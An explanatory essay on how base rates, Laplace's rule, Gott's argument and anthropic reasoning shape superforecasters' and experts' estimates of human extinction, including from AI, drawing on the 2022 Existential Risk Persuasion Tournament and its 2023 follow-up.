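# How base rates and status-quo priors shape superforecasters' estimates of human extinction

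## What superforecasters were asked, and what a base rate is

Superforecasters are generalists who earned the name through high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within two years. In 2022 and 2023, researchers asked groups of them how likely humanity is to go extinct before 2100, from any cause and from AI in particular. Their estimates were far lower than those of specialists in AI risk. In the 2022 study, the median superforecaster gave AI-caused extinction a 0.38% chance, compared with 3% for the median AI expert.

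Superforecasters gave low figures partly because humanity has never gone extinct, civilization has survived plagues and world wars, and societies usually change slowly. Reasoning from the past has a good reputation on ordinary questions, such as whether a government will fall by December. Extinction is harder to forecast this way because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

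### Who superforecasters are

The name "superforecaster" dates from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team took part in a competition that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on questions about elections, conflicts and economies. After each year, the team scored everyone against what had happened and put roughly the top 2% to work together in small groups. It did not consider degrees or job titles when selecting them.

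Superforecasters' track record covers short questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison spanning six years in which the average question stayed open for 214 days. A question about 2100, asked in 2022, stays open more than a hundred times as long.

### The outside view

The method comes from research on why plans go wrong. In the late 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people predict how long a project will take by thinking through the project itself, and are too optimistic because they ignore how similar projects turned out. Kahneman had seen this on a team in Israel that expected to write a school textbook on judgment and decision-making in about two years but took eight. After the team made its estimate, he asked its curriculum specialist, who had guessed much the same, how comparable teams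 had done. The specialist recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years.

Kahneman later called the team's first way of guessing the *inside view*, which means forecasting from a causal account of the particular case. The *outside view* means forecasting from the record of similar cases before looking at the details of this one. The *reference class* is the set of similar cases (here, other curriculum teams), and the *base rate* is how often an event happened in that class (here, 40% never finished).

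Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner made the outside view central to *Superforecasting* (2015), their account of how the best forecasters work. They advise starting with the outside view and then adjusting for the details of the case. When asked whether a certain family owns a pet, most people start from what they know about the family. A good forecaster first looks up the share of American households with pets, 62% in the book's example, and then adjusts that number for what is known about the family. People who start with the details tend to stay near the first number those details suggest.

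The base rate supplies a *prior*, the probability someone assigns to a claim before considering a piece of evidence. The evidence then multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a feeding bowl on the porch is ten times as common among pet owners as among other people. Seeing one would raise a 62% prior that someone owns a pet to 94%, because odds of 62 to 38 become 620 to 38. The same bowl would raise a prior of 0.1% only to about 1%. A forecaster who starts with a very low prior can therefore accept a good deal of evidence and still end with a low estimate.

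A *status-quo prior* puts most of the probability on the world continuing roughly as it is. It is looser than a base rate because it doesn't require a count of past cases. The two give nearly the same answer on short-term questions, such as whether a government will survive the next six months, because most governments do and anyone can check how many have. An event without precedent has no past cases to count, so a forecaster who cites the "outside view" may be relying on the status-quo prior alone.

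### A case where the data exist

Natural pandemics show the method working as intended. Scott Alexander went through the arithmetic in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He read the historical record of plagues as giving a base rate of about 25% per century for a large natural pandemic. In 2022 there were some 78 years left before 2100. A 25% chance per century is a 75% chance of getting through a century without one, so the chance for the shorter period is

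1 − 0.75^0.78 ≈ 0.20, or 20%.

The same rate expressed per year is a *hazard rate*, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Here it is about 0.29%.

The next step is to adjust the historical rate, which is probably too high for this century because most of the centuries in the record had no germ theory, vaccines or disease surveillance. In the 2022 study the experts put the chance at 8% and the superforecasters at 4%. Alexander found both reasonable as readings of the history, and neither is far from what a non-expert might estimate after an hour with the record. The experts' figure implies that modern conditions cut the yearly danger to a bit over a third of its historical level, and the superforecasters' figure implies a cut to less than a fifth.

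Alexander also noticed that, in the wider results, the two groups gave similar estimates when they had clear past data to use, but diverged on events that had never happened, such as global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe.

### The 2022 tournament

The study was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October 2022. Its forecasts predate ChatGPT, which was released a month after the tournament ended. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports 169 participants. Bridget Williams, in an Institute post on the non-AI questions, divides these into 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar's companion post on the AI results, written with the Institute, reverses the two numbers, but its own table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions,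 so Williams's figures are the correct ones.

The experts included published AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology, and generalists from think tanks who study existential risk. Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was himself worried about AI, wrote afterwards that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a fraction of the participants. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) noted from the full report that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament's experts were therefore a narrower group than the profession at large, and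 may have leaned toward people who were already worried.

Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone and could add written reasons. Later the organizers put them into teams to discuss the numbers and agree on a team forecast. Each team wrote a shared document with the best argument for its median, the arguments for higher and lower figures that members found plausible, and the points still in dispute. McCluskey counted 59 questions and thought participants' efforts to persuade each other were spread too thinly across them.

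*Extinction* meant a fall in the world population to below 5,000 people, and *catastrophe* meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Alexander doubted that anything in recorded history clearly qualifies as a catastrophe. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death may each have killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. The superforecasters' median estimate for a catastrophe caused by natural pathogens was 1%, a quarter of their estimate in the pandemic example above.

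It is hard to reward people for accuracy on a question that resolves in 2100, and impossible if humanity is extinct by then. The organizers offered money for persuasive reasons and for accurate forecasts of nearer events. For dates after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Participants scored better the closer those predictions came. Those who predicted others' forecasts best gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people).

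Hadshar points out that the superforecasters did better because they were better at predicting one another; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts together for years, and people who share a starting point will do well on such a measure whether or not the starting point is sound. The result is therefore weak evidence that the low numbers are accurate.

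These were the final medians for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |

The expert column covers all the domain experts in the rows for any cause, but only the 29 or 30 AI experts in the AI rows. Superforecasters' and experts' estimates differ by a factor of about eight for AI extinction and two for natural pandemics. Months of argument hardly changed these gaps, even though participants could earn money for changing minds.

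The superforecasters expected the danger of extinction from AI to grow, with most of the risk to come after 2050. Their median estimates were 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. A constant hazard that reached 0.38% by 2100 would have reached about 0.14% by 2050, more than four times their median for that year. Their estimates therefore already reflected some view of how AI would develop.

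These estimates may be less precise than their decimals suggest. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, said in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." When the Institute surveyed the public about extinction, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered the answers by a factor of a million. An employee of the Institute expected superforecasters to be less affected because they are more used to probabilities. That seems likely, but nobody had tested it. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would change the answers by a factor of 1,000, while 3% is only about eight times 0.38%.

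### The 2023 follow-up

The Institute studied the disagreement again over eight weeks in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, with fewer people and more time for each. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had argued their case well. They also recruited a concerned group of 11 AI safety researchers and other specialists whom they expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid for the project, recommended many of this group. The question was broader than in 2022. Participants estimated the chance that AI causes an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. The median skeptic spent 80 hours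 reading, arguing online and meeting in pairs on video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Together they looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The skeptics' median started at 0.10% and the concerned group's at 25%. The Institute reported final medians of 0.12% and 20%, and several participants who changed their estimates credited events in the news rather than the other side's arguments. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed, the gap between these medians doesn't measure how far superforecasters and experts differ in general, but the study provides a long written record of how each side reasons.

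### Two readings of the low numbers

One reading is that the superforecasters were well calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred of the things they call 1% likely comes true. On this view, they treated extinction much as they treated plagues. They started with what usually happens, adjusted for what is different now, and did not adjust further on the basis of long, untested chains of argument. Predictions of doom have a poor record, and people who make a career of studying one danger are not a random sample of those who have thought about it. On this reading, 0.38% would be about what a careful person should have said in 2022, and the burden of proof would fall on anyone arguing for a higher figure.

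The other interpretation is that the superforecasters failed to update. Machines more capable than people have never existed, so humanity's long survival may have little bearing on what such machines would do. A forecaster who starts from that survival record anyway, and asks for evidence that could arrive only once the danger was well advanced, will give a low estimate almost regardless of how large the danger is. In that case, the 0.38% estimate would mostly reflect the low prior the forecasters started with.

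We can't tell which of these readings is right just from how hard the superforecasters were to persuade, because the experts were just as hard to persuade. Nor can anyone score the forecasts for 2100 until it is far too late to use the result. The evidence has to come from how well the same habits of reasoning worked on questions that have since resolved, and from whether and how the forecasters revised their estimates as AI changed after 2022.

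## What humanity's survival so far says about extinction

Humanity has never gone extinct, so forecasters have no past cases to count, but they can estimate the risk from how long humans have survived. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. An old formula for estimating risk from an unbroken run of that length gives about a 0.04% chance of extinction by 2100, a tenth of what the median superforecaster gave for AI alone. The same formula gives 50% if the count starts in 1945.

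### From quiet years to a probability

The formula is the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance p of happening every year. Laplace's prior treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n years in a row without the event is (1 − p)^n, and the average of that over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). The average chance of n + m quiet years in a row is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing 1/(n + m + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that m more quiet years will follow the n already seen:

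(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

The chance of at least one event in those m years is whatever remains:

m/(n + m + 1).

For extinction, n is 200,000. The forecasters answered in 2022, 78 years before 2100, so m is 78. The result is 78/200,079, or 0.039%, about 1 in 2,600.

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same answer with a different argument. He assumed that someone who observes a thing at no special moment is equally likely to see it at any point in its lifetime. There is then a 95% chance that they see it in the middle 95% of its lifetime, when its remaining time is between 1/39 and 39 times its age. For a species 200,000 years old, that range is 5,100 years to 7.8 million years. The chance that a species n years old ends within the next m years is m/(n + m), which is Laplace's formula without the 1. For the next 78 years, that chance is again 0.039%.

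Both arguments rely on humanity's age alone, which is sensible only when nothing else is known. For example, Gott's formula gives even odds that an hour-old marriage will end within the next hour. A wedding guest should reject that estimate, because the guest knows they are seeing the marriage at its start rather than at a random moment.

### Which rates the record rules out

Laplace's answer depends partly on his flat prior. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used no prior and asked which extinction rates would make 200,000 years of human survival improbable. They assumed a constant hazard rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). As a function of μ, this is the *likelihood* of the rate, or how probable the survival record would be if the rate were μ. Their baseline rate, 1 in 100 million a year, makes that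 record almost certain.

A yearly extinction rate of about 1 in 87,000 makes humanity's 200,000-year survival record a tenth as probable as the baseline does, because ln(10)/200,000 is about 0.0000115. A rate of about 1 in 14,000 makes it a millionth as probable, because ln(1,000,000)/200,000 is about 0.000069. The paper concludes that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is likely below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Over the 78 years to 2100, those limits add up to about 0.09% and 0.56%.

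These ceilings are upper limits on the extinction rate, not estimates of it, and they are based on likelihood ratios, which aren't quite probabilities. "A tenth as probable" means a likelihood ratio of 10 against the rate in question. Someone with good independent grounds for expecting a higher rate could still believe in it after a ratio of 10, but almost nobody could after a ratio of a million.

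The date of 200,000 years ago comes from fossils found in Ethiopia. A skull found more recently in Morocco pushes the date back to about 315,000 years ago, though it has some more primitive features. The record could also start at the split from the Neanderthals or with the first members of the genus *Homo*. Each of these earlier starting points gives a longer record and therefore a lower estimate of extinction risk. The table converts the published upper limits on yearly extinction risk to chances of extinction by 2100 and adds Laplace's rule for comparison.

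| Start of the count | Years survived | Laplace's rule, by 2100 | Ceiling, record a tenth as probable | Ceiling, record a millionth as probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopia) | 200,000 | 0.039% | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Modern humans (Morocco) | 315,000 | 0.025% | 0.06% | 0.34% |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.013% | 0.03% | 0.19% |
| First *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 0.004% | 0.009% | 0.06% |

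Other evidence about natural hazards fits these figures. The highest fossil-based estimate Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which would give a typical mammal species a 0.014% chance of extinction by 2100. The median human-like species in the fossil record lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every six million years, and the giant lava floods linked to past mass extinctions occur every 20 to 30 million years.

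One estimate has volcanic eruptions of more than a thousand cubic kilometres recurring every 17,000 years, which is close to the looser ceiling, but an eruption of that size need not cause extinction. People survived Toba, the most severe eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, that volcanologists remain sceptical that a single eruption could cause human extinction.

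Humanity's survival so far is good evidence that the risk of extinction from natural causes alone is low, and several independent lines of data support this. Forecasters have good reason to put the chance of natural extinction by 2100 at a few hundredths of a percent or less.

### Why the starting date matters so much

All the starting dates in the table are biological, and the choice among them changes Laplace's answer by a factor of ten. Historical starting dates change it far more. Counting from the beginning of farming, roughly 10,000 years ago, gives 0.8% by 2100. Counting from 1750, around the start of industrialization, gives 22%. Nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, 77 years before the tournament, and with n = 77 the rule gives

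78/(77 + 78 + 1) = 78/156 = 50%.

Neither the long window nor the short one is neutral. Counting from 200,000 years ago assumes that the dangers of the 2050s resemble those of the Stone Age. Counting from 1945 makes the answer depend almost entirely on Laplace's prior, though it looks more realistic. With no years of data at all, the rule would give a 78/79, or 99%, chance of extinction. This is because the prior is flat, so it treats a yearly extinction risk between 50% and 51% as just as likely as one between 0% and 1%, which hardly anyone believes.

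Under a different prior, the 77 years of survival since 1945 change the estimate little. A forecaster could start with the prior that Laplace's rule would give after 998 years without extinction, which makes the average yearly risk 1 in 1,000. Before considering anything since 1945, this forecaster would put the chance of extinction over a 78-year period at 7.2%. Taking the 77 years of survival into account lowers that to 6.8%. Survival to 2022 is barely evidence against a yearly risk of 0.1%, because humanity would still have had a 93% chance of surviving that long. It is somewhat stronger evidence against a yearly risk of 1%, under which the chance would have been 46%.

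Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, objects to the short window for another reason. He compares time with latitude. If he knew only what lay south of Barcelona, where he worked, he could count the few people between himself and the nearby Mediterranean and wrongly conclude that few people live to his north. His mistake would be choosing the Mediterranean as a landmark because it is close. History always offers a recent landmark too, and we can't see future ones, so Simpson argues that nobody should forecast humanity's imminent end from the small number of people born since nuclear weapons appeared.

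That is a fair warning against choosing 1945 arbitrarily. But the date still matters because nuclear weapons, unlike the Mediterranean in the analogy, are a possible cause of extinction. Anyone estimating the yearly risk from nuclear weapons has to start counting when the weapons first existed, which leaves too few years to settle much.

### Dangers newer than the record

Humanity's survival up to 2022 provides no evidence about how likely very capable AI is to cause extinction, because no machine built by then could plausibly have ended the species on its own. Suppose one person thinks that very capable AI, once it exists, will carry a 0.001% chance of extinction, and another thinks 50%. Both should expect that no AI killed everyone in the previous 200,000 years, so the survival record is equally probable on either view. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and it should not change either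 person's odds.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their result only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, and they think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. They use the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Using his lower figure, if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was still about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the looser ceiling on natural risk. Both inputs are guesses, and Kennedy had no way to calibrate his, but the example shows that even a small chance of extinction per war can raise the total risk above that ceiling.

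Toby Ord, one of the paper's three authors, is also known for some of the higher published estimates. Hadshar's comparison table includes Ord's figures from *The Precipice* (2020), which give a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe within a century from natural causes and a 10% chance from AI. Ord's term covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. The two estimates are consistent because he applies humanity's survival record to natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes, but not to AI.

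One argument for applying the survival record to AI is that humanity has survived dangerous inventions before. Fire, farming, dense cities and gunpowder had no safety record when they were new, so the 200,000 years may be evidence about the risk from dangerous inventions in general, including AI. This is a better argument than simply pointing out that we're still here, but it fails if the pace or power of invention has changed, because a long record limits only the average past rate. If the yearly risk had jumped from nearly zero to 1% in 1945, the average over 200,000 years would have risen by about 1 in 260,000 a year, well under even the tighter ceiling. The record therefore can't rule out a very large recent increase in danger. It also can't settle the dispute over whether AI belongs in the same comparison class as earlier inventions.

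Old hazards that modern life makes worse form a middle category. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins relay risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the 2019 bound leaves out how ancient threats would interact with modern civilization's weak points. Air travel can spread a disease worldwide in days, and a nuclear power might mistake a small asteroid impact for an attack. The record still helps a little in such cases. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing everyone must also claim, on Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' figures, that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by somewhere between 14 and 870. People can debate whether such an increase is plausible, but the record doesn't offer even that starting point for AI.

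### Only survivors can look back

A well-known objection to taking the 200,000 years of human survival at face value is that nobody could have observed anything else. If humans had died out 100,000 years ago, nobody would be around to record it. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the *anthropic shadow*. They argued that observers will underestimate the frequency of disasters severe enough to have prevented those observers from existing. Suppose, as in an example from the 2019 paper, that humans could evolve only after ten million years without asteroid impacts. Every human astronomer would then find a ten-million-year period without impacts in the past, however often asteroids usually strike.

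Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their bound. In their model, a new human species can study its own past only after it reaches "observerhood", which could mean language, writing or science. They then recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate, given that humans reached that stage before dying out.

In the simplest version, observers arise through a single lucky step with a constant chance per year. If the step takes 20,000 years on average, the looser ceiling on annual extinction risk rises from 0.000069 to 0.000073. If it would normally take billions of years, that ceiling rises only to 0.000083, while the tighter ceiling rises proportionally more, from 0.000012 to 0.000019. In that second case, the looser ceiling on the risk of extinction by 2100 would be about 0.65% instead of 0.56%, and the tighter one about 0.15% instead of 0.09%.

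The distortion stays small because a high extinction rate would usually leave survivors with a short history. If human species typically lasted 1,000 years and normally needed a million years to produce observers who could study their past, a few lucky species would still produce them, but nearly all of those would have done so within about 1,000 years. A history of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence of a low extinction rate, even though only survivors can observe it.

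The reply fails if observerhood can't come early. If it always takes a fixed time τ, the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)). When τ is close to the full 200,000 years, the exponent is close to zero for every μ, so the record provides almost no information about the extinction rate. Models that require many steps in sequence give much the same result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find these models implausible. Sixteen steps are enough to make a 200,000-year wait typical under an extinction rate at their looser ceiling, but the chance of observers arriving within the first 100,000 years is then below 0.02%. They see no grounds for being so confident that observers could not have arrived that early. As evidence that the timing can vary, they cite artwork and advanced tools in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour spread through Europe and western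 Asia.

This evidence is suggestive at most. Making tools and ornaments takes far less knowledge than dating fossils, and no group of people developed science in the first 190,000 years. The case for the bound looks stronger when it rests on species whose survival has no bearing on whether humans exist. Extinction rates for other mammals and other members of the human family are also low. If humans had survived the Toba eruption by luck, other large primates should show signs of harm, but most of the great apes and their relatives show no collapse in numbers at that time.

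There is a further reason to doubt the anthropic shadow, which is that the correction depends on a disputed rule about how observers should reason. The correction treats the existence of observers as given. A rival rule, the *Self-Indication Assumption*, tells people to reason as though chance had picked them out of all possible observers, so that a hypothesis gains weight if it makes observers more likely to exist. In the fixed-time model, the chance of lasting long enough to produce observers is e^(−μτ). Multiplying the corrected likelihood by that factor gives

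e^(−μτ) × e^(−μ(t − τ)) = e^(−μt),

which is the original likelihood with no correction at all. Philosophers have not agreed on which rule is right. For the forecasts of AI risk it makes little difference, because selection effects can only distort a record that exists.

### Counting births instead of years

Observer reasoning can also raise the estimate. Gott's argument assumed that we live at a random point in humanity's span of years. The *doomsday argument* assumes instead that each of us is a random person among everyone who will ever be born. If around 100 billion people have been born already, a total of ten trillion or more looks unlikely, because it would put us among the first 1% of all humans.

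The formula has the same form as Gott's. If r people have been born so far, the chance that fewer than B more will ever be born is B/(B + r). An article in Scientific American applies this to 117 billion past births and 132 million births a year, and finds a 50% chance that the last birth falls between 295 and 2,659 years from now. Simpson, writing in 2016, uses 100 billion past births and 140 million a year. That rate would add about 12 billion births by 2100, so the plain formula gives a roughly 10.5% chance of extinction by then. He allows the number of past births to be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which raises the result a little, and reports a 13% chance that humanity does not survive the century. He puts the yearly risk at about 0.2%.

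The same style of argument gave 0.039% when applied to years rather than people. The estimates differ because one recent year is 1 part in 200,000 of humanity's time so far but about 1 part in 700 of its births, since far more people are alive now than in the Stone Age. The assumption that we are "typical" gives no reason to choose one unit over the other.

The usual objection to the doomsday argument relies on the Self-Indication Assumption, under which the probability that we exist is proportional to the total number of humans, N. The probability that any given human has our place in the birth order, r, is proportional to 1/N. The two factors cancel, so we learn nothing from r about the future except that N is at least r.

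Simpson replies that this ignores the number of other civilizations. Imagine a million balls spread evenly over an unknown number of urns and numbered from 1 in each urn. Someone mixes all the balls and draws one marked 20. Each urn with at least 20 balls holds exactly one such ball, so the draw is evidence for many small urns rather than a few huge ones, however many balls there are overall. If planets are like urns, a universe with more observers could have more civilizations, and our birth rank would still suggest that ours is fairly small.

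The urn mathematics is sound, but applying it to humanity requires further assumptions. Simpson assumes that the sizes of civilizations follow a power law and puts a particular prior on the smallest size. Nobody can check either choice because we know of only one civilization. The same reasoning would also have given everyone born very early in human history a badly wrong answer. Simpson accepts this, arguing that a method with 98% confidence should fail 2% of the time. The estimated number of years remaining also depends on the birth rate, so halving births would double it. Many scientists reject the argument, according to Scientific American.

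The calculation only weakly supports a 13% risk, but it counts against a common assumption about the 2022 results, that an outside view of extinction must give a low number. Simpson's method uses only a count from the past and no details of any danger, yet its estimate is more than twice the 6% that the tournament's experts gave for extinction from all causes.

### How the forecasts compare with the record

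Next to these figures, the superforecasters' estimates look like two different kinds of forecast. The table compares their median estimates from the 2022 tournament with Laplace's rule for the same dates. The natural-causes column excludes disease, which the organizers asked about separately.

| Extinction by | Laplace's rule, 200,000 years | Superforecasters, natural causes | Superforecasters, all causes |
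|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.004% | 0.0004% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 0.014% | 0.0014% | 0.3% |
| 2100 | 0.039% | 0.0043% | 1% |

The superforecasters' natural-cause medians work out to about 1 in 2 million per year at every date, which amounts to treating natural extinction as a constant background risk. Adding their 0.0018% for natural disease barely changes this. The medians also nearly match the results of Laplace's rule when the count starts with the first *Homo* two million years ago (0.0004%, 0.0014% and 0.0039%). That may be a coincidence, since published frequencies for asteroids and eruptions could produce similar estimates.

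The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from all causes is only two and a half times Laplace's figure by 2030, but about 20 times as high by 2050 and about 25 times by 2100. Their 0.38% for AI alone is roughly ten times Laplace's figure for all causes. The rule gives 1% only if humanity's survival is counted from about 7,700 years ago. Relying on survival alone would have produced far lower numbers, so most of the superforecasters' 1% must reflect a judgment that new dangers have appeared. They did not say exactly which dangers. Their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%. The rest could reflect unnamed future dangers or loose arithmetic, since the organizers asked about total risk separately and medians needn't add up.

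Williams reports that the superforecasters' median date for human extinction was the year 15,000, and the experts' was 6261. Gott's rule, applied to 200,000 years of history, gives humanity even odds of lasting another 200,000, so both groups expected a much shorter future than humanity's age would suggest. They also expected more risk per year before 2100 than after it. If the yearly risk were constant, even odds of extinction by the year 15,000 would imply about a 0.4% chance by 2100, less than half of what the superforecasters gave. For the experts, the same calculation gives 1.3%, compared with their forecast of 6%. Participants argued over whether humanity is in a "time of perils", a period of unusual danger that ends if people survive it, and both groups' medians fit that view.

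Some forecasters used the doomsday argument when they estimated how many people are still to be born. It can't have been the main influence on the superforecasters, because their median was 500 billion future births, and Simpson's version of the formula gives only a 17% chance of that many. The experts' median of 135 billion is much closer to the formula's midpoint of 100 billion.

The teams appealed to the past less often than one might expect in their written reasons on AI. The plainest appeal Hadshar quotes comes from a team in which some members called AI extinction very improbable "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate." The quoted passage gives no figure or set of cases for that base rate. A base rate of past human extinctions would be zero on any interpretation, so these members presumably meant something wider, such as disasters that killed a large share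 of humanity. Another team cited people's proven ability to adapt to massive changes in their conditions. This is a claim about why humanity survived, so it is more likely to apply to a new threat than a count of the years survived.

Both teams combined their appeal to the past with a practical argument. The members who invoked the base rate also argued that the logistics of killing nearly everyone would be formidable. The team that cited adaptability also cited the difficulty of reaching eight billion people spread across the earth, many of them in remote places.

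## Why forecasters think killing everyone is far harder than killing many

Those logistical arguments split the risk of extinction into two steps. A disaster has to kill a great many people, and then the same disaster or its aftermath has to kill almost everyone who is left. In symbols,

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe).

The formula fits the tournament's questions because the population can't fall from eight billion to below 5,000 by 2100 without a catastrophe along the way. It would have to shrink by an average of 60% every five years, far more than the 10% that counts as a catastrophe. Forecasters who think humanity is durable give the second factor a low value, so they can expect a catastrophe this century and still think extinction very unlikely.

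### What the superforecasters' medians imply

Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a rough value for the second factor, which the organizers didn't ask for. The table uses the superforecasters' medians for 2100, as Hadshar reports them. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the study's funders worried that the question might spread dangerous information.

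| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural disasters other than disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

By this measure, the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. The AI experts' medians imply a still higher chance for AI, 25%. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction was lower than their estimate for catastrophe by a factor of about six for AI, 54 for nuclear war, and more than 500 for natural disease. They therefore seem to have thought that human durability offers less protection against AI than against war or disease.

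However, the ratio of two medians is not the same as the median of the forecasters' own ratios. Suppose three forecasters put catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and extinction at 0.5%, 0.02% and 0.1%. The medians are 2% and 0.1%, so the ratio of extinction to catastrophe is 5%. But the forecasters' own ratios are 50%, 1% and 1%, so the median ratio is 1%, and none of the forecasters has a ratio of 5%. Medians also don't show how much forecasters disagreed. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a very optimistic estimate (leaving out zeros) was lower for AI extinction than for nuclear extinction, although the superforecasters' median was five times higher for AI.

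Participants in the 2023 study differed just as widely when they compared the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity with the chance of it killing 99.99%. Rosenberg and colleagues refer to them by pseudonyms. Pascal, from the concerned group, noticed that the skeptics thought the smaller toll was about ten times as likely as the larger, while the concerned group thought the two were about equally likely. Yet Hank thought the smaller toll was four or five times as likely, and Dean put it at 2.1% and the larger toll at 1.5%, a ratio of 1.4.

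The tournament ratios also change with the date. For AI, the ratio is 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100, which makes sense if later systems are more capable. But the nuclear ratio also rises ninefold, from 0.2% to 1.9%, even though the superforecasters expected the world's stock of warheads to grow only from 12,700 in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's post on nuclear risk. Some of them may have chosen very small probabilities without checking them against each other. The ratios are probably accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

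### What survived earlier disasters

People who call humanity durable may mean that the species, civilization, or particular institutions will survive. The tournament's extinction question was only about whether the species would survive.

The Black Death is the usual example of a disaster that killed a large share of a population without coming close to wiping it out. Plague killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351, and the population didn't recover until about the sixteenth century. But the kingdoms of England and France survived and kept fighting the Hundred Years' War.

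The Toba eruption may have brought the species closer to extinction. In the 1990s the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that it had cut humanity to perhaps 10,000 people or fewer, which would help explain why humans vary so little genetically. Other researchers think the small groups that left Africa could have produced much of the same genetic pattern, and the South African communities that thrived through the eruption are evidence against a worldwide collapse. Toba is an example of humans recovering from very small numbers only if Ambrose was right, because otherwise the eruption wasn't severe enough to test how few survivors a recovery requires.

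Counting these few cases can't produce a low ratio. Under Laplace's rule, after humanity has survived n catastrophes, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 1/(n + 2). Treating the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and Toba as three survived catastrophes gives 20%, close to the superforecasters' ratio for AI. Reaching their 1.9% for nuclear weapons would take about 52 survived catastrophes.

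The low nuclear ratio must therefore come from forecasters' views of how a nuclear war would unfold. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they expected the great powers to aim mostly at the Northern Hemisphere, and thought nobody would target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. They disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Some thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global war would. A few suspected that campaigning for arms control had influenced the research. These inside-view arguments may be right, but humanity's long survival doesn't show that they are.

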